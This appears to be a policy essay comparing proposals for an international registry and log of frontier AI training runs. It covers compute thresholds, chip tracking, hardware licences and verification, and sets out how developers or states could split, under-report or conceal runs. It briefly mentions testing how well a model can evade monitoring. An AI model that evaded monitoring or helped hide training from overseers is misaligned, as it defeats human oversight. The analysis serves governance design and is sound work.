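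An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would help align these national systems and monitor whether governments kept to agreed safeguards. Its role would resemble Kyoto's annual registry assessments and expert reviews more than its transaction log, because it would examine each national system without having to approve each entry. Belfield links the agency to a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state without certified regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. This would give states a strong reason to take part, unless they could make such chips themselves or smuggle them in.

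Belfield expected international governance to focus on five to ten companies, each able to carry out a frontier run only once or twice a year. At most, that would mean:

10 companies × 2 runs = 20 reports a year

Kyoto registries recorded about 400,000 transactions in the year to October 2010. A log of 20 training-run reports would need much less automation, because staff could read each report individually. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more runs and probably more companies.

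The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes recording computing power instead. Under the plan in its *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, anyone who owned a large computing cluster in a member state would report its location and capacity to a Global Compute Registry. Owners would also verify their customers' identities and report who had access and whether each customer was training a general or a specialised model. An international consortium open to all countries would run the registry and publish an annual report on the computing power available worldwide.

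If an AI company rents a cluster for a large training run, the company that owns the cluster has to report the customer, so the AI company can't hide the run just by staying silent. The owner may not know much about the model, though, and an AI company that trained on its own cluster would still be reporting on itself.

Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance programme, has argued for international reports from both developers and computing providers. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), one purpose would be to detect companies that spread training across providers and borders to avoid national rules. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations in one country and 5 × 10^25 in another to train the same model:

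(6 + 5) × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

If a developer splits a training run between two providers, each may see a job below 10^26 operations even though the total is above that threshold. Only someone with both reports could notice. Detecting split runs is a better reason for a central log than preventing double counting, which does little harm with training runs. Trager acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality and that governments might need exceptions for national security.

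The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has drafted a treaty with a much stricter purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty's *Article IV* sets these limits:

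| Size of training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run to an international agency, the ISIA, before it starts |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the agency's council has authorised an exception |

A separate ban covers post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP.

The report would be a state declaration, even if a private company was doing the training. It would include all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and the state would have to give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period, and the state could appeal against excessive delays. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training, and order a pause if they showed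 worrying capabilities.

Of the four proposals, MIRI's is the most like the Kyoto log in letting a central body block an action in advance. But the log cancelled a transfer after 24 hours without a message, whereas under MIRI's draft treaty a month without a response from the agency would count as approval. This rule protects developers from a slow agency, but an overloaded agency could let a run through without examining it.

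The draft treaty would keep declared runs secret from other states unless the agency found a violation, whereas Kyoto registries had to publish their non-confidential records. Secrecy might make governments more willing to declare sensitive projects, though other governments would have to trust the agency's judgement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

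### The diplomatic proposals of autumn 2026

Governments have recently asked for more international oversight, but in general terms. In September 2026, a group of leaders and ministers published a joint statement, which appears in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

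The statement does not mention training runs, a registry or a computation threshold, though verification might eventually require records of training. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission had supported it by 22 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. A registry limited to the signatories would have missed most of the largest training runs, which American and Chinese companies carry out.

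Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went a little further in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September, suggesting that states consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. He also said that AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares the idea to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions.

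That convention, adopted in 1992, required governments to report their emissions. Binding national targets, tradable units and a transaction log came later, with the Kyoto Protocol. An AI convention could also begin with reporting and leave stricter rules for later. But Balakrishnan did not propose a registry or a duty to report training runs, and UN members have not agreed to negotiate a convention based on his suggestion.

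Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a further declaration by 9 November. The governments included France, which had not joined the September statement by 22 September. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation findings. This international database could help governments compare finished models, but it would not record which training runs were under way.

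The UN is unlikely to settle the matter soon. It already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both, said that governments could not review the powers of the panel and the dialogue until 2027 or 2028 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). States can still propose resolutions at any time. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that sharing information about AI incidents was a more achievable task for international bodies.

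### What a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 would capture

Every reporting system triggered by computation needs a threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed most of that year's models from one of the leading developers.

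The totals are low even with post-training included, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models being above California's threshold. Anthropic has not published a total for each model, so outsiders can't tell exactly which ones the threshold covers.

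The effect of a given total differs widely between the rules. Belfield puts GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other rows here are hypothetical:

| Computation used in training | EU notice | California's and New York's definition | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | No | Not covered | Report before starting |
| 5 × 10^24 | No | Not covered | Ban |
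| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | Yes | Not covered | Ban |
| 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Not covered | Ban |
| 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Covered | Ban |

A threshold of 10^25 would add every model between 10^25 and 10^26, probably including many of the Claude models that California's definition misses. It might not cover all of them, because according to Kaplan many used considerably less than 10^26, and any that used less than 10^25 would still be excluded.

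Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has likewise said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold can therefore limit incident reporting as well as reports on models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

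The objection to a lower threshold is that it reaches smaller companies as training gets cheaper. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor, made this argument against Anthropic's draft federal bill, which he said would set the line at 10^25 and eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A revenue test like California's would address much of this objection by exempting start-ups. But it would also exempt a small, well-equipped company that trained a dangerous model, so it is better suited to limiting paperwork than to finding every risky run.

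Moving the line once would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. The LessWrong reply gives a rough example, based on guesses about Anthropic's models. If a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and better methods then made training three times as efficient, a company could reach the same level with:

3 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

Another threefold gain would bring the figure down to about 3.3 × 10^25, so a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing California's threshold. Belfield had warned that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. MIRI's draft treaty addresses the problem by restricting research on better training methods and letting the agency's technical staff change the thresholds. These measures are far more intrusive than a reporting rule.

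Some other measure might track capabilities more closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to developing new AI.

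Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to risk than computation, but nobody can run them before the model is trained. Belfield says governments use computation because they often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. A company can estimate its computation in advance, so a government that wants notice before a run starts has few alternatives. The most workable rule would probably require an advance report for runs above a threshold of 10^25 operations or lower, and also a report if tests show that a smaller model has dangerous capabilities. The EU's rules already do part of this, because the Commission can act on a model below the EU's threshold.

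## What a central log could check in a training-run report

Several writers have borrowed ideas from carbon markets for AI, but no published proposal seems to copy the Kyoto log. McKernon and colleagues want national registries with a common format and no central checker. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) comes closest in structure. It proposes that national AI offices keep registers, assign identifiers and share key information through a common data model, but it covers AI systems and the companies that operate them, not training runs. The message sequence, data fields and checks described here therefore adapt the Kyoto rules, and nobody has tested them.

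### From first filing to completion notice

Suppose a French company plans to train a model in a rented data centre in Norway. Each country keeps a national registry of training runs, and the two registries communicate only through a central log. The reporting could go as follows:

1. Before the run starts, the company tells the French registry which chips it will use, where, for how long and for roughly how much computation.
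2. The French registry confirms the company's identity, gives the run a number and sends the report to the log.
3. The log acknowledges the message. It checks that it can read the report, and then looks for contradictions within the report and with other records.
4. The log sends the French registry a response code. The code means that the log has recorded the run, has recorded it with a query, or could not read the report.
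5. The log forwards the site details to the Norwegian registry, which confirms them, corrects them or answers that it knows of no such run.
6. During the run, the company reports large changes, such as extra chips, a new site or a later finishing date. It also confirms at fixed intervals that the run is continuing.
7. When training stops, the company files a completion notice with the computation it actually used. The log compares this with the plan and closes the record.

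The Norwegian registry corresponds to the buyer's registry in a Kyoto transfer. But a Kyoto registry had to terminate a transaction that failed a check, whereas in this version the company can start training even if its report fails one.

A log of training runs should not copy Kyoto's rule that a transaction lapsed after 24 hours without a message. Cancelling a stalled transfer left the units where they had been. But a training run in Norway continues whether or not the French registry answers its messages, so cancelling the record would only hide the run. The log should keep the record open and mark it as overdue. The numbered notices that UNFCCC used for required cancellations are a better model. The log could number its reminders in the same way and list those still unanswered after 30 days.

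Reconciliation would be simpler than under Kyoto because there would be only a few dozen open runs. The log and each registry could check every run number every night without first comparing totals.

### What a report would contain

A central log needs much less information than a national regulator. These fields would be enough for the checks described below:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run number | Country code, year and serial number |
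| Companies | Developer, data-centre owner and cloud provider |
| Linked runs | Numbers of earlier runs whose models this run uses |
| Sites | Location and host state of each data centre |
| Chips | Model, quantity and dates of use at each site |
| Peak speed | Operations per second for each chip at the numerical precision used |
| Utilisation | Share of peak speed, and whether the company measured or assumed it |
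| Dates | Planned and actual start and finish |
| Computation | Estimated and final totals, with data preparation and later training shown separately |
| Method | How the company calculated the total |
| Status | Planned, running, paused, abandoned or complete |

The field for linked runs matters because companies often build one model from another. The counting rules in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) include the original training in a fine-tuned model's total, and the training of both models in the total for a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small model distilled from it. The small model's total is 9.5 × 10^25, but without the link it would appear to be below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

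There are two common ways to calculate the total. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies in the EU may estimate it from the hardware or from the model's architecture, and must keep a record of their method. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. For the architecture method, a common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 31 trillion tokens, would need about:

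6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.1 × 10^13) = 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The rule covers only the first stage of training, and only models that use all their parameters for every token. Still, a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to ask questions.

Companies may not want to send their model sizes and data quantities to an international body. McKernon and colleagues propose that national registries collect both confidentially. A national registry could then compare the two estimates itself and report to the log only whether they agree. This is a practical reason to have national registries as well as a central log.

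### Four kinds of automatic check

Checks of format and identity would carry over from Kyoto almost unchanged. The log would confirm that the message came from the French registry, that the run number was new, that the chip model existed and that the end date was later than the start date. Nearly all the transactions terminated by the Kyoto log were technical failures, so most early flags would probably come from these checks.

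The log would also check for duplicates and missing updates. France and Norway might each register the same run under a different number, so the log would compare sites, dates and chip models to find reports that might describe the same run. The same comparison could reveal a single run that a company had reported as two smaller ones. Missing updates are easier to detect. If a run should have finished on 31 March and the log had no completion notice by the end of April, it would send a reminder.

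The arithmetic check would recalculate the total from the other fields. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds of use

The log would compare the result with the declared total and each applicable threshold, and flag impossible values such as a utilisation of 120%. It would need its own list of chip speeds, because one chip can have several. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second, which is the speed of its general-purpose circuits. The circuits that do most of the calculations in AI training reach about 10^15. A company that used the lower figure would understate its total by a factor of about seven, perhaps unintentionally.

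A false number can still pass all these tests if the rest of the report is consistent with it. Finding one requires records from somebody else, such as the data centre, the cloud provider or the host state. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers add up each customer's computation from allocation logs, billing records and usage data, check the result against the chip-hours they billed, and report twice a year. They designed this for American export controls, where the reports could show whether a foreign provider had sold a customer more computing power than its licence allowed.

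They rate the method's effectiveness as medium because a customer can split work among providers that do not share information. They want providers to share it, as banks do to detect fraud. Robert Trager's international reports would carry such information across borders.

### A mismatch of 15,000 chips

Suppose the French company reports 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. It expects 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

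30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is well above the EU's threshold and slightly below the 10^26 used in California and New York. The data centre then reports that it assigned 45,000 chips to this customer for the same 90 days. At the same speed and utilisation, they would have performed:

45,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The company's report passes the arithmetic check because its figures agree with one another, but it fails the comparison with the data centre's figures. The log flags the difference of 15,000 chips and also flags that the higher number would take the run past 10^26. It sends both flags to the French and Norwegian registries.

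The company may have lied, but there are several innocent explanations:

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The other 15,000 chips were answering users' questions | Logs of the jobs on those chips |
| They were spares and mostly idle | Usage and power data |
| They were training a different model | A report with another run number |
| They joined the run only for its last week | Dated allocation logs |
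| All 45,000 took part, at about 27% utilisation | Measured utilisation |

If the last explanation is right, the company reported the wrong number of chips but the right total. The chips that arrived late would not take the run past 10^26 either, unless they had been used on it for about 13 days or more.

The assumed utilisation matters just as much. If the original 30,000 chips had run at 43% instead of 40%, the total would have been just over 10^26. Avellar and Grunewald allow providers to assume a standard utilisation when they can't measure it, so two honest estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

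Billing records would help investigators check how many chips a training run used. Using 30,000 chips for 90 days takes 64.8 million chip-hours, and using 45,000 takes 97.2 million. If a company reported the lower figure but the data centre billed it for the higher one, the company would have to say what it did with the other 32.4 million chip-hours, and investigators would have to establish whether the answer was true.

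Matching figures would not prove that a report was accurate, because the data centre might have copied its number from the company's order, or the company might own the data centre.

### Runs that nobody reports

All these checks start from a report, or at least from a data centre's record of a customer. The Kyoto log could rely on records because a Kyoto unit existed only in the registries, and nobody could use one without sending a message. A training run, however, uses physical chips and electricity, and it produces the same model whether or not anyone reports it.

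In this respect, a training run is more like a tonne of emissions than a Kyoto unit. Kyoto relied on national inventories and expert reviewers, rather than the transaction log, to account for emissions. A log of training runs would need similar accounting and review, or it would contain only what companies and governments chose to report.

The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to an owner, but identified the data centres housing only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use these data in *How to Catch a GPU*, think about a million chips would still be unaccounted for, which gives a rough idea of how much could go unreported.

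Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by its large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling is harder to distinguish from that of an ordinary building. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment would make the search harder.

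With the speed and utilisation from the example above, clusters of these sizes would reach the two legal thresholds in roughly the following times:

| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years |

The lower a reporting threshold is, the easier it is to hide a run that exceeds it. A cluster at the edge of what satellites reliably detect could pass the EU's threshold in a month. A run above 10^26 FLOP is harder to hide because finishing it in a reasonable time takes tens of thousands of chips.

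### Would numbered chips restore a countable quantity?

AI chips already have serial numbers, and few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all the advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track each change of owner, much as Kyoto registries tracked units. Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

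Such a registry would need to prevent real double counting, since one chip cannot be in both Singapore and Malaysia. But someone can move a chip without updating its record. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the alleged scheme, its members had already shipped the real servers when they showed inspectors replicas that did not work but had the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a list would not have detected the substitution.

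Serial numbers therefore need physical checks behind them, and each method has its own weakness:

- **On-site inspection.** Inspectors count a sample of chips, confirm that they are working and look for signs of tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges this possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.
- **Random returns.** A regulator picks serial numbers and gives the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy. This does not reveal what the chips were doing, and embassy staff would have to recognise a fake.
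- **Response times.** A chip replies to a signal from a server at a known location, and a fast reply shows that it is nearby. This works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, and an attacker who controls the server can fake the result.

Even a perfect chip registry would record only computing capacity. If it listed 30,000 chips at a site, those chips could perform at most 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which sets an upper limit on any training run there in that time. The registry could not show whether the chips had trained a model or served customers.

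*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to close this gap. A data centre records what its chips do, lets inspectors verify a sample, and then shows that too little chip time is left for a forbidden run. Suppose a site with 45,000 chips has 4.05 million chip-days available over 90 days. Inspectors verify that the declared run used 2.7 million and that serving customers used 1.2 million. The remaining 150,000 chip-days would allow about 5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, which is below the EU's threshold, but 1.3 × 10^25 at full speed, which is above it. The inspectors would therefore have to decide how efficient a hidden run could be.

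Inspectors could verify the declared work by repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They think that if governments made a serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on training in data centres within a few years, using special-purpose hardware and one jointly verified centre.

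Sensors outside the chips might help too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic as raw evidence of what the cluster did. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that chips drew while idle or answering requests, and trained a program to recognise that pattern and raise an alarm when the current looked different. The program detected, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with permitted work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

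Kimpson's program learned what normal use looked like from a first recording of permitted work, and that recording was the weak point. If the operator secretly trained a model during it, the program could later miss hidden training and raise no false alarms to suggest a problem. An inspector would have to control the recording.

### Would tradable compute allowances?

A government could also create permits that exist only in records, as Kyoto did. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests capping the total computation for high-stakes training runs and issuing tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same run. For example, the run of 9.3 × 10^25 would need permits for about 1.4 × 10^26 with a multiplier of 1.5, or about 7.4 × 10^25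 with a multiplier of 0.8.

A log could then check, as it did under Kyoto, that no permit is used twice, because a developer that used the same permit for two runs would break the cap. But the log could count only the permits, not the computation itself. A developer that under-reported its computation would need fewer permits, just as a state that under-reported its emissions would have needed fewer Kyoto units. A cap would therefore give companies a reason to under-report that a simple duty to report does not. Christoph expects random audits and rising penalties to deter this, but acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold.

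Bornstein and Bedi also propose tradable allowances, but only for running finished models for customers. Their aim is to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would hold back research, so their system would create no allowances for a log of training runs to count.

A licence that the chip itself enforces comes closer to a Kyoto unit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a small file that a regulator signs electronically. It names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of the chip's work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence names it, and rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. It then counts down the allowance and stops working at zero. Petrie's example allowance of 10^15 cycles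 would last about six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

Like a Kyoto unit, the licence has a number and works only once. A chip does no work without a licence, so the licence limits what happens in the data centre, unlike a permit in a database. Petrie thought that within about a year, a software update could bring a basic version to chips already sold, if they had certain common security features. The H100 appears to have them.

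The log could count chip time, but the licence does not distinguish training from answering customers, so a regulator would still need a report to know what the time was for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that someone who tampered with the meter could use a chip beyond its allowance. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the rest of the licence if their readings differ, and also recommends physical seals that inspectors can check. Owners could also stockpile licences, so before issuing more, a regulator would want proof that the chip had used its old ones.

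### Approval before a run or a flag afterwards

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ on timing. Four would require an authority's approval before training, and five would require reports on the use of computing power. Three would require both.

Requiring approval before a run can prevent a dangerous one, which a later flag can't do, but it also makes companies wait. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the international agency would have 30 days to respond. A company planning to train on 30,000 H100s could have $900 million of chips idle during that time, based on Bornstein and Bedi's value of $30,000 per chip. It could reduce the cost by applying early and using the chips for other work in the meantime.

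If the chips needed licences, an outage at the licensing authority could stop them all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making licences valid for several days, so that operators have time to restore communication by satellite or deliver new licences by hand. This would have solved the Kyoto log's problem with outages, but a regulator that wanted to stop a run would have to wait for the current licence to expire.

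Without locked chips or on-site inspectors, an approval requirement binds only developers that apply. A company planning a secret run would neither ask permission nor file a report, so approval and reporting systems differ mainly in how they treat declared runs.

Advance notice of declared runs gives a government much of the benefit of an approval requirement without making companies wait for permission. The EU's notice can work this way if companies estimate total compute before starting a large run, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* advises. A regulator that objected to a planned run could then intervene under whatever other powers it had.

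A flag is useful only if someone can still respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause AI development, in which the country that is six months behind secretly resumes. At the start of the pause, that country would need 12 months to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. These inputs come from a scenario, not measurements. Even so, the Paris Agreement's practice of comparing some trades up to 15 months later would be too slow for such an agreement, though it might be good enough for a registry that only collected statistics.

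Better algorithms are a problem for both systems, because governments may have to update their thresholds very often, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns. Approval covers only runs above the threshold on the day of the application. If a log collected reports from a lower threshold, governments could search its old records when their own thresholds changed. For example, if the log had recorded every run above 10^25, a government that cut its own threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 could find the earlier runs it had missed.

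Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes it harder to decide what needs approval. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. One technical remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips, because training across groups sends far more data between them than answering users' questions does. In a reporting system, the sites would report under a common run number and the log would add up their totals, but only if the developer admitted that they were working together.

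Runs also change after they start. The French company's run would pass 10^26 if it continued for an extra week. An authority could approve a maximum, say 9.5 × 10^25, and require a new application before the run exceeded it. The authority would then need running totals, so the company would have to send updates during training in either system. If the company abandoned the run after 60 days, it would still have a model partly trained with about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and another team could continue training it. The log should therefore keep the numbers of abandoned runs and add their computation to the total of any run that builds on them.

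## Security, trust and enforcement in an AI version

How much a log of training runs could reveal depends on whether the reports come directly from companies, from governments, or from national registries that collect companies' filings.

### Three reporting routes

Only one of these routes, the EU's notice, is in use for training runs, so most of the entries below are inferences from the routes' designs.

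| Test | Firm filing | State declaration | Hybrid registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Only firms that the central body can penalise | Any run the government knows about, including its own | Firms under national law, and the government's own runs if the treaty covers them |
| Independent evidence | None, unless data centres and cloud providers also file | None, unless inspectors or other states supply it | Data-centre reports and other countries' registries |
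| Exposure of secrets | Full company files in one international database | Depends on how much the treaty asks for | Full files at home and a short record abroad |
| Effect of an outage at the centre | Firms can't file until it ends | Governments can't file until it ends | National registries keep collecting reports |
| Ability to expose a dishonest state | Some, if a firm reports what its government would prefer to hide | Little without inspectors | Some, if another country has a matching record |

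Having companies file their own reports works in the EU because the European Commission has legal power over companies that sell there. A United Nations body would have no such power over a developer in California or Hangzhou. Even the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that its AI Office depends on developers' own documentation of their data sources and filtering, and that nobody continuously monitors whether that documentation is true. This finding is about training data, but the computation figures that companies report have the same weakness.

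*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how, under nuclear treaties, each government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and international inspectors regularly measure it. The inspectors also use tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer to find secret sites. Without the inspectors and the tips, the records would contain only what governments chose to declare.

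The best argument for a hybrid of national registries and an international log is that governments already have the powers it needs. A government can order a company to file reports, search its offices and fine it, and the company can appeal in a familiar court. Belfield adds that a government could allow only compliant companies to accumulate the large stocks of chips that frontier training requires. Sensitive details would stay in the national registry, and the international log would receive little more than a run number, a site, dates and a rough total of the computing used.

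A shorter record also leaves the log less to check. If France reported only that a run would use between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the log couldn't repeat the arithmetic and would have to rely on the French registry's. France could partly make up for this by sending a digital fingerprint of the full file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single digit in the file would change the code, so inspectors would notice if France later showed them a different version. The registry would have to add a long random number to the file before calculating the code, or a spy could try likely figures until the code matched. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the file was false from the start.

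### When a government helps to hide a run

The argument for a hybrid assumes the government wants accurate reports. Suppose the French company from the earlier example trains its model on 30,000 chips in Norway, and the French government tells its registry to leave the run out. The Norwegian data centre still reports its customer to the Norwegian registry, so the log has a site record without a matching run. France then has to supply a run number or explain what the company was using the chips for.

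According to IFP, an American think tank, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. If so, a Thai registry of large cloud customers could have recorded the training run regardless of what China reported. IFP notes that American developers also use a lot of computing power in third countries.

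The host's record would not help if the host government knew about the training run and kept it secret, or if the customer rented the chips through a front company that nobody connected with it. The customer could also claim that the chips were answering users' questions rather than training a model.

If the company trains in France instead, no other country has a record of the job. It may have a record of the chips. The full version of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers. They think even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Suppose that these records show 100,000 chips going to French buyers, while French data centres declare only 70,000:

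100,000 − 70,000 = 30,000 chips to explain

The gap would justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model. The chips might be in storage, or a buyer might have resold them. Sales records would also miss smuggled chips. And if France declared all 100,000 chips but lied about what 30,000 of them were doing, the two sets of records would match, so inspectors would have to examine how the data centre used its chips.

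The hardest case is a state that makes its own chips and trains on its own territory, as China increasingly can. Other countries would have no sales records for those chips and would have to find the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit comes from a satellite test in which the program missed every smaller site in its sample. Aircraft can capture more detail but need permission to fly over, and getting electricity records requires the power company's cooperation. A state hiding a run could refuse both the permission and the cooperation.

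Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although the larger number would be difficult to hide. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. A state could therefore conceal a run above the thresholds now used in Europe, California and New York. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 report, writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

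People who work on a hidden training run might still reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These three could start sooner than the technical methods, most of which still need years of development. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government that is hiding a run can also threaten anyone who might talk.

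To use such evidence, the log would need a way for a third country to report a suspected site. Kyoto's log had no such channel, because only registries could send it messages. A tip might be mistaken or malicious, and an intelligence agency might refuse to show how it knew. But the suspected state's response can also be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other parties can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate. Under a similar rule, France could face consequences for not answering questions about its 30,000 missing chips, even if nobody established how the chips were used.

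Governments might avoid these difficulties by leaving out the runs that are hardest to verify. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the treaty they signed instead excluded underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. An AI agreement could exclude military training in the same way. That would make it easier to sign, but a government could then hide a commercial run by classifying it as military.

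### Protecting information

Thieves broke into carbon registries to steal units they could sell, but someone who broke into a registry of training runs would mostly want the information in it. A competitor could use a planned run's size and finishing date to estimate when to expect a new model. A foreign intelligence service would probably care more about the location. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that AI companies can't currently prevent it. A registry that listed each run's site next to the developer's security measures would help these groups choose a target.

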